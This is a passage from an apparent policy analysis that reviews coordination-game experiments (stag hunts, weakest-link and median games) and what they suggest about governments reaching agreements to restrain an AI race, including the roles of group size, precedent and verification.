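Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran some of the first experiments. In their 1990 study, players chose among three actions. Two formed a stag hunt, and the third was a cooperative action that was never a player's best choice, whatever the other player did. In *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) report that players did not always reach the best equilibrium.

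In 1992 the same four economists published results for a plain stag hunt. Each player earned 1,000 points if both took the risky action, and a player who took it alone earned nothing. The safe action earned 800 points whatever the other player did, so the critical belief was 0.8. Thirty people played 22 rounds with changing partners. According to Silva, 57% of them took the risky action in the first round and 3% in the last.

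Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) used three games with that same critical belief. In each, mutual cooperation paid 45 and cooperating alone paid 0. The games differed in what the safe action paid:

| | Both play safe | Only this player plays safe | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 40 | 35 | 0.8 |
| Game 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Game 3 | 12 | 42 | 0.8 |

A player who guesses wrongly about the other therefore loses much more in game 1 than in game 3. A player who cooperates alone gives up 40 in the first and only 12 in the third. The experimenters divided 192 people into groups of eight, and each person played 75 rounds with partners drawn at random from their group. In the three games combined, cooperation fell from 63% to 24%. Devetag and Ortmann note that behaviour settled down faster when wrong guesses led to larger losses, and they count small losses among the conditions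 that help players to cooperate. The three games would have produced the same results if behaviour depended only on the critical belief.

Schmidt, Shupp, Walker and Ostrom (2003) got a more hopeful result. Players cooperated more often than not, even though they responded to changes in risk dominance but not to changes in payoff dominance. The experiment used four games, with payoffs scaled here so that mutual cooperation pays 100 and cooperating alone pays 0. In two games the safe action paid a certain 50, which made the critical belief 0.5. In the other two the critical belief was 0.75. The safe action paid a certain 75 in one of these, and in the other it paid 60 if both players chose it and 80 if only one did. In the part of the experiment where nobody met the same partner twice, 160 people played eight rounds, and cooperation rose from 61% in the first round to 66% in the last.

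These groups drew opposite conclusions from their results. As Dal Bó and colleagues point out, Cooper and his co-authors wrote that "coordination failures always occur", while Schmidt and his thought their players' choices supported Harsanyi and Selten's preference for payoff dominance. Some of the disagreement comes from the payoffs, since half of Schmidt's games were easier. Some may come from how often people expected to meet again. Among earlier experiments with a critical belief of 0.8, Dal Bó and colleagues found more cooperation where the same two people were likely to play each other more often.

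Clark and Sefton (2001) tested that directly. In the first round, 30% of players cooperated if they were going to change partners each round, and 60% did if they were going to keep the same one. A player with a fixed partner can accept a loss in one round to show that they intend to cooperate. Rival governments also keep facing each other, so experiments with changing partners may understate their chances of cooperating. But a government can only do this if it would survive the loss from holding back alone in the first round, and some people who fear a race to superintelligence think it would not.

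### When the payoffs kept changing

Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) changed the game in every round. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and cooperating alone paid 0, in units that the experimenters converted into money. The safe action paid *x*, a new random number between 0 and 1, so *x* was also the critical belief. They also shuffled the labels of the actions so that players could not just repeat "the first option". Groups of eight played 75 rounds.

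| Critical belief | Cooperation in the first 10 rounds | Cooperation in the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 85% | Almost 100% |
| Above 0.5 | 65% | About 90% |

If players had followed risk dominance, cooperation would have been close to zero in the bottom row. But by the end they were cooperating almost regardless of *x*. Devetag and Ortmann suggest several reasons. No two rounds were alike, so players could not easily learn from earlier rounds of the same game and had to look for a principle that worked in all of them. Risk dominance and payoff dominance favored the same outcome in about half of the rounds, which gave players practice at reaching the better outcome when it was easy. Players also knew from the instructions that they would stay with the same seven people throughout.

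The design resembles a global game in that payoffs vary from one round to the next, but the theory applies only when each player receives a private, slightly wrong reading of those payoffs. Here both players in a pair saw the same *x*, so the result doesn't refute van Damme and Carlsson's proof. It does suggest that parties to a varied series of agreements, some of them easy, could learn to expect cooperation in the harder ones.

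### How common failure is

Devetag and Ortmann concluded from their survey that failure to reach the better equilibrium is probably unusual, both in ordinary life and in experiments. The survey covered two-player stag hunts and group games in which the result depends on the lowest or the middle contribution. In both, many changes helped people reach the better equilibrium, such as making the safe action less attractive, keeping the same partner, or letting players talk. They argue that most of these changes also make an experiment more like real life. On this view, early experimenters found so much failure because they had removed the things people normally use to avoid it.

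A figure like 3% doesn't show how often failure happens in the real world, because Devetag and Ortmann collected ways of producing success, not a sample of real situations. They acknowledge that summarising experiments can hardly settle how widespread the problem is.

Silva's later collection of ten experiments is less encouraging. It covers 33 games, 182 sessions and about 2,500 people. In every game, the safe action is risk-dominant or the two actions tie, and the players could not talk and did not keep the same partner. In 77% of the sessions, at least half of the players cooperated in the first round. By the last round, at least half were playing safe in 71% of the sessions. Average cooperation fell from 61% to 37%. In 18% of the sessions, though, at least four players in five were still cooperating at the end.

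So cooperation usually failed when the critical belief was high and players had no way to talk and no lasting partner. Two governments negotiating over AI would have both, but they would also have far more to lose than a student who misses out on a few dollars. Battalio and his co-authors' results suggest that these higher stakes could make cooperation harder, because people gave up on it sooner when a wrong guess cost them more money.

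Possible losses can also push players towards the better outcome. Rydval and Ortmann tested whether people would avoid a safe action that was certain to lose them money, and found a weak shift towards the better equilibrium. If governments came to see mutual racing as a certain loss rather than a modest gain, that might help an agreement a little.

### Whether a rule or a number predicts better

In almost three quarters of the games that earlier experimenters used, the critical belief was between 0.67 and 0.8, so it was hard to tell how much its size matters. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore tested 16 different stag hunts. Mutual cooperation always paid 90 points (R) and mutual safe play 60 (P). The payoff for playing safe against a cooperator (T) was 25, 45, 65 or 85, and the payoff for cooperating alone (S) was 10, 20, 30 or 40. Seventy students at Brown University played all 16 games at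 once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every time. At the end, the experimenters picked one game from one round and paid each student $35 per 100 points earned in it.

Each cell below gives the critical belief, followed by the share of students who cooperated in the last round.

| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 25 | 0.24: 97% | 0.32: 96% | 0.38: 91% | 0.43: 57% |
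| T = 45 | 0.31: 96% | 0.40: 80% | 0.47: 40% | 0.53: 19% |
| T = 65 | 0.44: 84% | 0.55: 36% | 0.62: 20% | 0.67: 10% |
| T = 85 | 0.80: 50% | 0.86: 21% | 0.89: 11% | 0.91: 9% |

Risk dominance predicts that most people will cooperate if the critical belief is below 0.5 and play safe if it is above. This prediction is right for 14 of the 16 games. It is wrong for the game with T = 45 and S = 20, where only 40% cooperated, and the students split evenly in the game with T = 85 and S = 40.

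But the rule leaves much of the variation in the table unexplained. Cooperation was 57% in one of the games where it was risk-dominant and 97% in another. The rule did even worse when Dal Bó and colleagues ran two of the games separately. In the game with T = 65 and S = 20, only 20% of the students who saw it among 16 games cooperated in the last round. When other students played only that game, cooperation rose to high levels as they gained experience, although playing safe was risk-dominant.

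The reason for this difference is unclear. To test whether 16 games were too much to think about, Dal Bó and colleagues gave other students a single game with five actions, but behaviour hardly changed. They did find that, in the first round, students were more likely to cooperate in a game if the games next to it on the screen favoured cooperation.

The rule did worse in the pooled results of eight earlier experiments. Among games with a critical belief between 0.5 and 0.9, average cooperation in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%. After Dal Bó and colleagues controlled for the size of the critical belief, whether cooperation was risk-dominant had no significant effect in that round. A critical belief 0.1 lower was associated with about 18 percentage points more cooperation. In the first round, only whether cooperation was risk-dominant had a significant effect, but very few of these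 games made cooperation risk-dominant, so the comparison is weak.

In the 16-game experiment, each reduction in the critical belief below 0.5 increased cooperation considerably, but above 0.5 its exact size made little difference. Dal Bó and colleagues point to the same pattern in experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which are closer to an AI agreement than a single stag hunt is. If the pattern holds for governments, lowering an agreement's critical belief from 0.9 to 0.6 might do very little for cooperation, while lowering it from 0.45 to 0.3 might increase cooperation a lot.

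The size of the critical belief is therefore a better guide overall than whether it crosses one half, which is a useful warning sign but not a reliable boundary. Dal Bó and colleagues also had another 70 students play for chances of winning a fixed prize, which should cancel out any dislike of risk. By the end these students behaved just like the others, so caution about money does not explain why people play safe.

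### What the critical belief leaves out

Two games that Silva takes from an experiment by Kendall (2022) have the same critical belief, about 0.54. On a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and cooperating alone is worth 0, mutual safe play is worth 0.93 in the first game and 0.15 in the second. After 75 rounds, 50% of players were cooperating in the first game and 88% in the second.

People seem to respond to the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing even when the critical belief stays the same, which matters for Katzke and Futerman's claim that an enormous gap makes restraint easier. *To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024) offers a likely explanation. Participants chose in many stag hunts without learning the results, and reported what they expected others to do. Risk dominance and payoff dominance each affected their choices independently, and differences in what they expected accounted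 for most of both effects. A larger prize may make a player more confident that others will cooperate, because they can be expected to want it too, even though it does not lower the confidence the player needs.

Silva proposes a measure that includes the gap, which he calls relative salience. On the same scale as before, let *a* be the payoff when both play safe and *b* the payoff for playing safe against a cooperator. Relative salience is then

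$$\sigma = \frac{e/(e+e^{a})}{e^{a}/(e^{a}+e^{1-b})}.$$

The top of the fraction grows as the payoff from mutual cooperation rises relative to the payoff from mutual safe play. The bottom grows as the loss from cooperating with someone who plays safe rises relative to the loss from playing safe against a cooperator. A value above 1 means cooperation should be more likely than playing safe.

Across the ten experiments, this measure predicted choices better than the critical belief did, and it predicted them better in the last round than in the first. Players generally ended up playing safe if the value was below 1, but cooperation stayed over one half on average only if the value was above about 1.15. When the value was within 5% of 1, the measure was of little use. In the remaining sessions, it classified 73% of last-round choices correctly, 9 percentage points better than assuming that everybody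 would play safe. That improvement is modest, and it could be smaller in new experiments because Silva compared several versions of the formula on the same data.

The running example has a relative salience of 0.96, within the range where the measure predicts little. Its critical belief of 0.75 suggests racing more clearly, but games with critical beliefs around that level have ended in almost every possible way. Even groups playing the same game can end up with very different results. In the game with T = 25 and S = 10, one of Dal Bó and colleagues' groups ended up with more than 90% of its members cooperating and another with fewer than 20%. Both groups had the same payoffs and instructions and came from the same university, so the difference probably began with what a few people happened to do in the early rounds.

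## How group size and history shape the result

Several companies, and probably several states, can build advanced AI, so a party that holds back may have to worry about more than one rival. In the hardest case, a single party that races ahead takes away the benefit of holding back for everyone else, so each party has reason to hold back only if it expects all the others to do the same.

### How small doubts add up

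Suppose there are *n* parties, and each of the other *n* − 1 holds back with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them hold back is *q* multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times. With the same payoffs as before, restraint is worthwhile only if

$$q^{\,n-1} \ge p^*.$$

The table shows how high *q* has to be.

| Critical belief | 2 parties | 3 parties | 5 parties | 10 parties | 15 parties |
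|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The running example has a critical belief of 0.75. A government that is 95% sure of each of nine others sees only a 63% chance that all nine will hold back, so it races, even though it has no reason to distrust any one of them. If the other nine reason the same way, they race too, and the 95% estimate was far too high.

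The result changes a lot if the others' choices are correlated. If the nine always act together, the chance that all of them hold back is 95%. If they act together half the time and independently the other half, it is about 79%, which is still enough. Choices could be correlated because governments react to the same accident or read the same evidence about the danger, or because allies follow one leading state, in which case the whole alliance counts as roughly one party. Correlation can also lower the chance. If a state is most tempted to break away when the rest are holding back, so that there is never more than one racer, the chance that all nine hold back falls to 55%.

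The relevant group size is the number of parties that could spoil the agreement by racing. A hundred states might sign while only a handful have the chips and expertise to race.

### The weakest-link game

Economists study this problem with the weakest-link game, also called the minimum-effort game, in which the lowest contribution decides what everyone gets. The best-known version comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chooses an effort *e* from 1 to 7, and player *i* earns, in dollars,

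$$\pi_i = 0.20\,\min(e_1,\dots,e_n) - 0.10\,e_i + 0.60.$$

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Someone who chooses 7 while another player chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because a player who goes higher pays for effort that earns nothing, and a player who goes lower saves 10 cents a step but loses 20.

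An extra step of effort therefore pays off only if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will go that high. This threshold is the same for a group of any size, but to reach it in a group of 15, a player needs to be about 95% sure of each of the others.

Seven groups of 14 to 16 students played this game for ten rounds. They could not talk, and after each round they learned the lowest effort in their group. Their first choices varied widely. From the fourth round on, the lowest effort was 1 in every group (Weber, *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*). By the tenth round, 72% of the players were choosing 1 (Crawford, 1991, *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*).

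The experimenters then made effort free for some of these groups, which removed the risk from choosing 7. The share of players choosing 7 rose to 84% at once and to 96% by the fifth round, so the players evidently understood the game. When the experimenters restored the cost, choices fell again, and within five rounds 84% of the players were choosing 1.

Finally, the experimenters took some of the people who had just failed twice in a large group and divided them into pairs, with the original payoffs. When the pairs stayed together, 90% of the players reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, and 12 of the 14 pairs settled on the best equilibrium. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend.

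A player who chooses 7 at a loss can persuade a fixed partner to choose higher too, but in a group of 15 this usually has no visible effect, because the lowest effort stays the same.

Crawford explains the collapse by comparing how easily each equilibrium breaks. If everyone in a large group chooses high effort and one person switches to low effort, all the others do better by switching too. If everyone chooses low effort, one person who switches to high effort only loses money. One person is therefore enough to destroy cooperation in a weakest-link game, whereas about 25 people had to slip at the same time in the population of 100 described earlier, whose members met in pairs.

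### How quickly success declines

Weber gathered results from several experiments with this type of game, all with seven levels of effort and groups that stayed together. The table shows how many groups had a lowest effort of 7 or 1 in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
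| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The largest drop in success comes between two players and three. This suggests that adding a third capable party to an AI agreement between two could reduce its chance of success more than adding a tenth to an agreement among nine. Few groups had six or more players, but their results all suggest that larger groups have more trouble coordinating. Di Girolamo (2015) also found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six.

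These players had no way to talk, and one careless choice could undo everyone else's effort. Less severe conditions help. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment in which groups did better when they played more rounds with less money at stake in each, so trying a higher effort cost less. In another experiment, with groups of five or seven, the result depended on either the second-lowest or the fourth-lowest choice. In the first round, players responded more to which choice counted than to group size. If an AI agreement can survive one or two racers, the number of parties may matter much less than it does in the weakest-link game.

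The cost of effort matters too. In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) paired students and had each choose an effort between 110 and 170. Each student earned the lower of the two efforts, in cents, minus either a quarter or three quarters of their own effort. At both costs, any effort level was an equilibrium if both students chose it. Sixty students played ten rounds, with partners drawn at random. Average effort started near the middle of the range at both costs, but by the fifth round it was clearly higher when effort cost less.

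Goeree and Holt combine cost and group size in one rule. Let *c* be the cost of one unit of effort as a share of what each player gains when the group's lowest effort rises by one unit. Their measure counts that gain once but adds up the costs of all *n* players, so a shared effort of *e* scores

$$e - nce = e(1 - nc).$$

The rule predicts high effort if *nc* is below 1 and low effort if it is above 1. In van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, *nc* was about 7, and most players ended up at the lowest effort. When effort was free, *nc* was 0, and almost everyone chose the highest. In their pairs, *nc* was exactly 1. That fits the results for players who kept changing partners, whose effort drifted in no clear direction, but it doesn't explain why pairs that stayed together succeeded.

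In these games, *c* is also the critical belief. By this rule, ten parties would reach full cooperation only if the critical belief were below 0.1. But most of the evidence comes from values far above or below 1, so it doesn't establish 1 as a precise boundary.

### When the first round decides

The large groups in the weakest-link experiment reached the same bad result wherever they started. In a closely related game, the starting point decided everything. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, put people into groups of nine and made earnings depend on the median effort, *M*, which is the middle one when all nine are put in order:

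$$\pi_i = 0.10\,M - 0.05\,(M - e_i)^2 + 0.60.$$

Everyone again earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. But one person's low effort can no longer reduce the whole group's earnings, and players lose money for choosing a number far from the median in either direction.

The first median became a precedent, an earlier outcome that players expect to be repeated. If it was 4, the group settled on 4, even though everyone could see that they would earn more at 7. Almost every group converged completely within five or ten rounds, and other experimenters later got the same result. A player who expects the others to repeat the last median does best to repeat it too, so the expectation is self-fulfilling.

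Devetag and Ortmann caution that the median and weakest-link experiments differed in more than whether one person could ruin the result. In the median game, the penalty for being out of step grew rapidly and could leave a player with a negative payoff, while in the weakest-link game it rose steadily and nobody could end a round below zero. The median game's harsher penalties may have kept people close to the previous median, so the comparison does not establish that precedents hold whenever one person cannot ruin the result.

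### Trapped by the past, or drawn back by temperament

A group may keep choosing the worse outcome because of what happened in its early rounds, or because its members are unusually cautious and would have played safe anyway. A change in expectations could help the first kind of group choose better but might do little for the second.

In *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?*, Al-Ubaydli separated these explanations by creating precedents at random. Seven players chose between a risky action and a safe one, and their payoffs depended on the median choice. In some groups, four of the seven players were computers that all made the same randomly selected choice for two rounds. Because they were a majority, they set the median. The experimenter then removed them, and the remaining three people played a third round. In other groups, all seven players were human, and after two rounds six of them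 continued in two groups of three.

| How the precedent arose | Good precedents that lasted | Bad precedents that lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Computers imposed it at random | 9 of 9 | 3 of 10 |
| Human players produced it themselves | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A precedent the players had created themselves predicted the third round perfectly. When chance had created the precedent, a good one raised the share of groups with a good result by only 30 percentage points, from 70% to 100%. Al-Ubaydli concludes that history matters, but less than earlier experiments suggested.

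He then tested the players' attitudes to risk by having them choose between lotteries. On average, people who had played safe in the first round were more averse to risk than those who had not. By contrast, Dal Bó and colleagues found that dislike of risk did not explain why their students played safe.

The computers' bad precedents may also have been so weak because everyone knew that machines had produced them. Players therefore learned little from a bad result about what the other people wanted. After two bad rounds among humans, by contrast, each player had good reason to expect the others to play safe again. The sample is small, since the 12 groups of three in the all-human condition came from only six original groups.

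A history of racing between governments would be more like the all-human condition, since each would have seen the other choose to race. But if the race had started through an accident or misunderstanding that both sides recognised, the experiment suggests they might find it fairly easy to stop.

### When a precedent meets a new game

A precedent may stop mattering when the payoffs change. In *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games* (Duffy and Fehr, 2014), 14 groups of ten students played a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma in turn. In both games, mutual cooperation paid 20 cents, mutual defection paid 10 and cooperating alone paid nothing. Only T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, changed. It was 10 or 15 cents in the stag hunts (critical beliefs of 0.5 and 0.67) and 25 or 30 cents in the prisoner's dilemmas.

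Students met random partners from their own group, and after each round the sequence had a five in six chance of continuing. This made cooperation a possible equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma, as long as everyone expected one defection to spread through the group. Each of the three stages lasted about 30 rounds.

| Value of T in the three stages | Cooperation in stage 1 | Cooperation in stage 2 | Cooperation in stage 3 |
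|---|---|---|---|
| 30, then 10, then 30 | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| 10, then 30, then 10 | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| 25, then 15, then 25 | 10% | 63% | 12% |
| 15, then 25, then 15 | 68% | 5% | 67% |

The groups in the top row had almost stopped cooperating by the end of the first stage. As soon as T fell from 30 to 10, 90% of their members cooperated. The students also immediately expected most of the others to cooperate. Likewise, groups that had cooperated almost perfectly stopped when T rose.

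Only two of the 14 groups carried a precedent from one game to the other, and in both cases the precedent was defection. One group had learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and kept defecting in the stag hunt. Four members tried to cooperate when the game changed, but they were too few to change what the rest did. The other group drifted into defection in its first stag hunt, kept defecting through the prisoner's dilemma, and mostly defected again when the stag hunt returned. Both groups played the versions with T at 15 and 25, in which the stag hunt was harder and the two games were more alike.

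Duffy and Fehr cite earlier experiments in which good precedents did carry over. In one, people who had coordinated well in a weakest-link game cooperated more in a later prisoner's dilemma. Precedents can spread between games, but they seem too weak to override a large and obvious change in incentives.

If governments behaved like these students, years of racing would not stop them from holding back once they saw racing alone as worse than mutual restraint. But a long record of restraint would not protect an agreement if a breakthrough seemed close and the prize for racing alone suddenly grew. The new payoffs appeared in a different colour on every student's screen, so each knew the others had seen the change. Governments would lack this big advantage and would have to guess how their rivals judged a new danger.

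### Growing a group slowly

If pairs usually succeed and large groups usually fail, one remedy is to start with a pair and add members gradually. Weber tested this with a version of the weakest-link game in which each player earned $0.90 if everyone chose 7 and $0.30 if everyone chose 1. Two people played several rounds while ten others waited. The others then joined, nearly always one at a time, until all 12 were playing. Everyone knew the schedule in advance.

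In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the group's lowest effort in every earlier round, and the players already in the group knew this. In three others, the newcomers knew nothing of the group's past. Five other groups played with 12 members from the start.

| Type of group | Lowest effort in the fourth round with 12 members |
|---|---|
| 12 members from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew, and newcomers knew the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
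| Grew, and newcomers did not know the history | 1, 1, 1 |

In all five groups that started with 12 members, the lowest effort eventually fell to 1. Nine groups grew to 12 with informed newcomers. In three of them, everyone chose 7, the highest effort, for at least two rounds at full size, and two more held a lowest effort of 3 or higher for at least two rounds. No earlier experiment of this type had produced a group of that size in which everyone chose the highest effort. But only nine groups grew this way, and when Weber counted each group as a single observation, their advantage over groups that started large was only weakly significant.

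Four of the nine groups failed. Three had dropped to 1 by the time they had 12 members, and the fourth began at 4 with its full membership and then fell to 1. Even so, all four stayed above 1 until they had at least nine members, and groups that start at that size reliably end up at 1.

Most of the drops in a group's lowest effort, 24 out of 34, came in rounds when newcomers joined. One group set a precedent that its lowest effort fell by one whenever somebody joined. Members came to expect the drop and began lowering their effort in advance, which made it happen.

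In a companion experiment, four people acted as managers and decided how quickly to add members to their groups. All four grew their groups too fast at first, and the lowest effort fell. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7. Waiting until a group is stable may therefore work better than following a fixed timetable.

Groups may not need a manager. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their groups and let groups merge. Large, efficient groups came to prevail in most of their communities. These grew from small "seed groups" whose members made the maximum effort and trusted each other not to panic over an occasional dip. People who doubted at first eventually joined. The design also made larger groups more productive, which gave members a reason to welcome others.

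The findings on gradual growth apply only partly to AI. The people waiting in Weber's experiment received a fixed payment and could not harm those who were playing. States outside an AI agreement could keep racing while the founding members held back, and might overtake them. Starting small makes most sense if the founders are far enough ahead to wait safely for others to join, or if the first steps would set them back little even if nobody followed. Newcomers should also be able to see the existing members' record, because in Weber's experiment groups that grew without that knowledge did worse than groups that started large.

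### Raising the reward after failure

Parties to an AI agreement may not get to start small, because the race has already begun. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) studied how groups can recover from failure. Four players acted as employees of an imaginary firm in a weakest-link game, where the lowest effort any of them chose determined the firm's output and everyone's bonus. The bonus was small at first, and most groups sank to the lowest effort level. The experimenters then raised the bonus.

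Coordination improved when the bonus rose, and a small increase worked as well as a large one. When the experimenters later cut the bonus, groups that had recovered mostly kept up their effort. Restarting the game without changing the bonus did not help. A higher bonus helped less after a longer period of failure, but it still helped.

Brandts and Cooper think the increase worked mainly as a signal. If it had worked only by changing the payoffs, a larger increase should have done more. Nearly everyone knew that they would all be better off if they all put in more effort, but nobody wanted to go first. The higher bonus gave all four players a reason to raise their effort at the same moment, and each knew that the others had the same reason. Almost all of them raised it at least a little. If enough of them raised it a lot, the slower ones usually followed.

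Some groups still failed because too few members made that first large move. The computer models of learning that Brandts and Cooper tried predicted far more failure than occurred. In the models, players who did not respond at first kept choosing low effort and brought their firm back down, but many real people who hesitated at first raised their effort strongly in later rounds.

The size of the reward may matter more in other settings. Devetag and Ortmann describe another experiment by the same two economists, in which groups succeeded more often as the best equilibrium became significantly more attractive.

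The firms' recovery lasted, whereas van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, which also had a spell of easier conditions, collapsed as soon as it ended. Size is one likely reason, since the firms had four members and those groups had 14 to 16. The firms' members could also see every colleague's effort, while most players in the large groups learned only the lowest. And choosing 7 cost the large groups' players nothing during the easier spell, so it didn't show what they would do once it became costly again. High effort still carried a risk in the firms, so members who chose it showed one another that they were willing to take that risk.

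## What seeing the others' choices changes

Members of the four-person firms that recovered from failure could see what every colleague had chosen, which gave them an advantage over van Huyck and colleagues' large groups. Verification would similarly let the parties to an AI agreement see one another's choices. In some experiments, players see only the group's lowest choice after each round, while in others they can watch everyone's choices and still change their own. Some groups have failed even when players could do this, but far fewer than when players saw only the lowest choice.

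### When players learn only the lowest choice

In most weakest-link experiments, players learn only the lowest effort in their group after each round. In a pair, a player can usually work out the partner's choice from this. For example, a player who chose 7 and learns that the lowest effort was 3 knows that the partner chose 3. Van Huyck and colleagues' pairs received only this information, as Crawford notes, and most of those that stayed together still reached the best equilibrium. In a larger group, the same player cannot tell whether one person held the group back or everyone else did.

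Repetition might make up for this, since a player with many rounds ahead could find it worthwhile to keep effort high until the others caught up. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which groups did better with more rounds and less money at stake in each, seemed to confirm this. Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart published it in 1998. They tested six groups of eight players in each version. One group reached the best equilibrium with 10 rounds, three did with 30, and five did with 90. Total stakes were the same in each version, so a single round was worth nine times as much in the shortest version as in the longest.

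In *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023) tested whether the extra rounds or the lower stakes had made the difference. They divided 312 people in Copenhagen into 78 groups of four, which played either 10 or 50 rounds at either high or low stakes. Neither more rounds nor lower stakes helped. Three of the 38 groups with 10 rounds reached the best equilibrium, as did four of the 40 with 50 rounds. First choices were similar to those in the earlier experiment, but players who started above the lowest effort soon dropped to it. In the earlier experiment, players at the lowest effort had been more likely to raise it when they had many rounds ahead.

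Gärtner and colleagues made their game harder because Danish students had coordinated unusually well in previous research. They made effort more expensive relative to its reward, which put the critical belief for each extra step at 0.67. That may be why so few groups succeeded, although groups of four should have found it easier to coordinate than groups of eight. Their experiment was also more than four times as large as the other, and it suggests that extra time does little to help players who see so little of one another's choices.

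### When players see every choice afterwards

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations*, tested the effect of showing employees everyone's effort instead of only the lowest. In the same kind of four-person firm, each employee chose 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of effort in each of 30 rounds. Nineteen of the firms began with a low bonus. At that bonus, an employee gained by working harder only if there was at least a five in six chance that all three colleagues would do the same. After ten rounds the bonus rose, which lowered the required chance to one half. In nine of these firms, employees saw everyone's effort after each round, and in the other ten they saw only the lowest.

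During the first ten rounds, the full record made no noticeable difference. When the bonus rose, many employees in both kinds of firm raised their effort at once. From the twelfth round on, average effort declined in firms where employees saw only the lowest effort, but kept rising in firms with a full record.

Brandts and Cooper trace the difference to the leaders, the employees whose effort in the previous round had been above the firm's lowest. Leaders tended to cut their effort in both kinds of firm, but the average cut was 75% larger where they could see only the lowest effort. The laggards, who had chosen the lowest effort, behaved much the same in both.

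The payoffs show why leaders needed the information. At the higher bonus, an employee who chose 40 while someone else chose 0 earned nothing in that round, compared with a certain 200 for choosing 0. If everyone chose 40, each earned 400. With ten rounds left, leading paid off if the last colleague caught up after fewer than five rounds. A leader who could see that two of the three colleagues had moved had good reason to wait for the third, but one who saw only that the lowest effort was still 0 could not tell whether anyone had followed.

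Another 20 firms started with the high bonus and had it cut after 20 rounds. The full record helped them coordinate at first, but it made no significant difference to how they reacted to the cut, because few employees reduced their effort. A full record may therefore be more useful for recovering from failed coordination than for maintaining coordination.

Other studies disagree about how useful a full record is. Berninghaus and Ehrhart, in *Coordination and information*, found that players' choices depended crucially on what they learned about the others. Van Huyck and colleagues announced every choice in some of their groups of 14 to 16, and Crawford concludes from the comparison that this made little difference. Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, count the studies by Berninghaus and Ehrhart and by Brandts and Cooper as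 evidence that a full record reduces failure. They count the experiments by van Huyck and colleagues and by Devetag (2005) as evidence that it does not.

Group size probably explains some of this. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that full information seems to help in small groups, with some exceptions. If one employee in a firm of four raises effort, the other three can see that a quarter of the firm has done so. In a group of 15, one person's increase is easy to dismiss, and the record will usually show several people at low effort. Most players in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups ended up at the lowest effort, so an accurate record would only have confirmed that cooperating was a mistake.

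Even in a group of moderate size, cooperation can succeed or fail when members see everyone's choices. Deck and Nikiforakis showed ten groups of six every member's choice after each round. Five groups climbed steadily to the highest effort, and four quickly collapsed to the lowest level or close to it. All ten had the same payoffs and the same kind of information about one another, but the choices they saw differed.

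### When players can still change their choice

A record shows choices only after they have taken effect. Deck and Nikiforakis also tested a live view, with 180 students in 30 groups of six. Each of the ten rounds lasted 60 seconds. Everyone started at an effort of 1 and could change it to anything from 1 to 7 as often as they liked, but only the effort in place when time ran out counted. In ten groups, members could watch everyone's choices during the round. In another ten, the players formed a circle and each could watch only the two people next to them. The other ten groups, described above, saw no one else's choices until the round ended. All 30 groups saw everyone's final choice after each round.

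| What players could watch during the round | Groups that reached the best equilibrium | Average lowest effort in the last five rounds | Average earnings (maximum $16.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 of 10 | 3.3 | $8.59 |
| Two neighbours | 4 of 10 | 4.0 | $10.00 |
| Everyone | 8 of 10 | 5.7 | $12.37 |

With only ten groups in each row, the difference between five successes and eight could be luck, but the differences in lowest effort and earnings between the first and last rows are much less likely to be luck.

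A full live view let players try a high effort at little cost. In one group, five members reached an effort of 7 within 11 seconds, but the sixth stayed at 1. By the twentieth second, many of the five had started to lower their effort. The same thing happened in the next two rounds. In the fourth round, the sixth member moved up to 7 after ten seconds, and the group finished every later round at 7. The three failed attempts cost the others nothing because they had time to lower their effort. With only a record, each attempt would have reduced a player's earnings for that round from 75 cents to 15.

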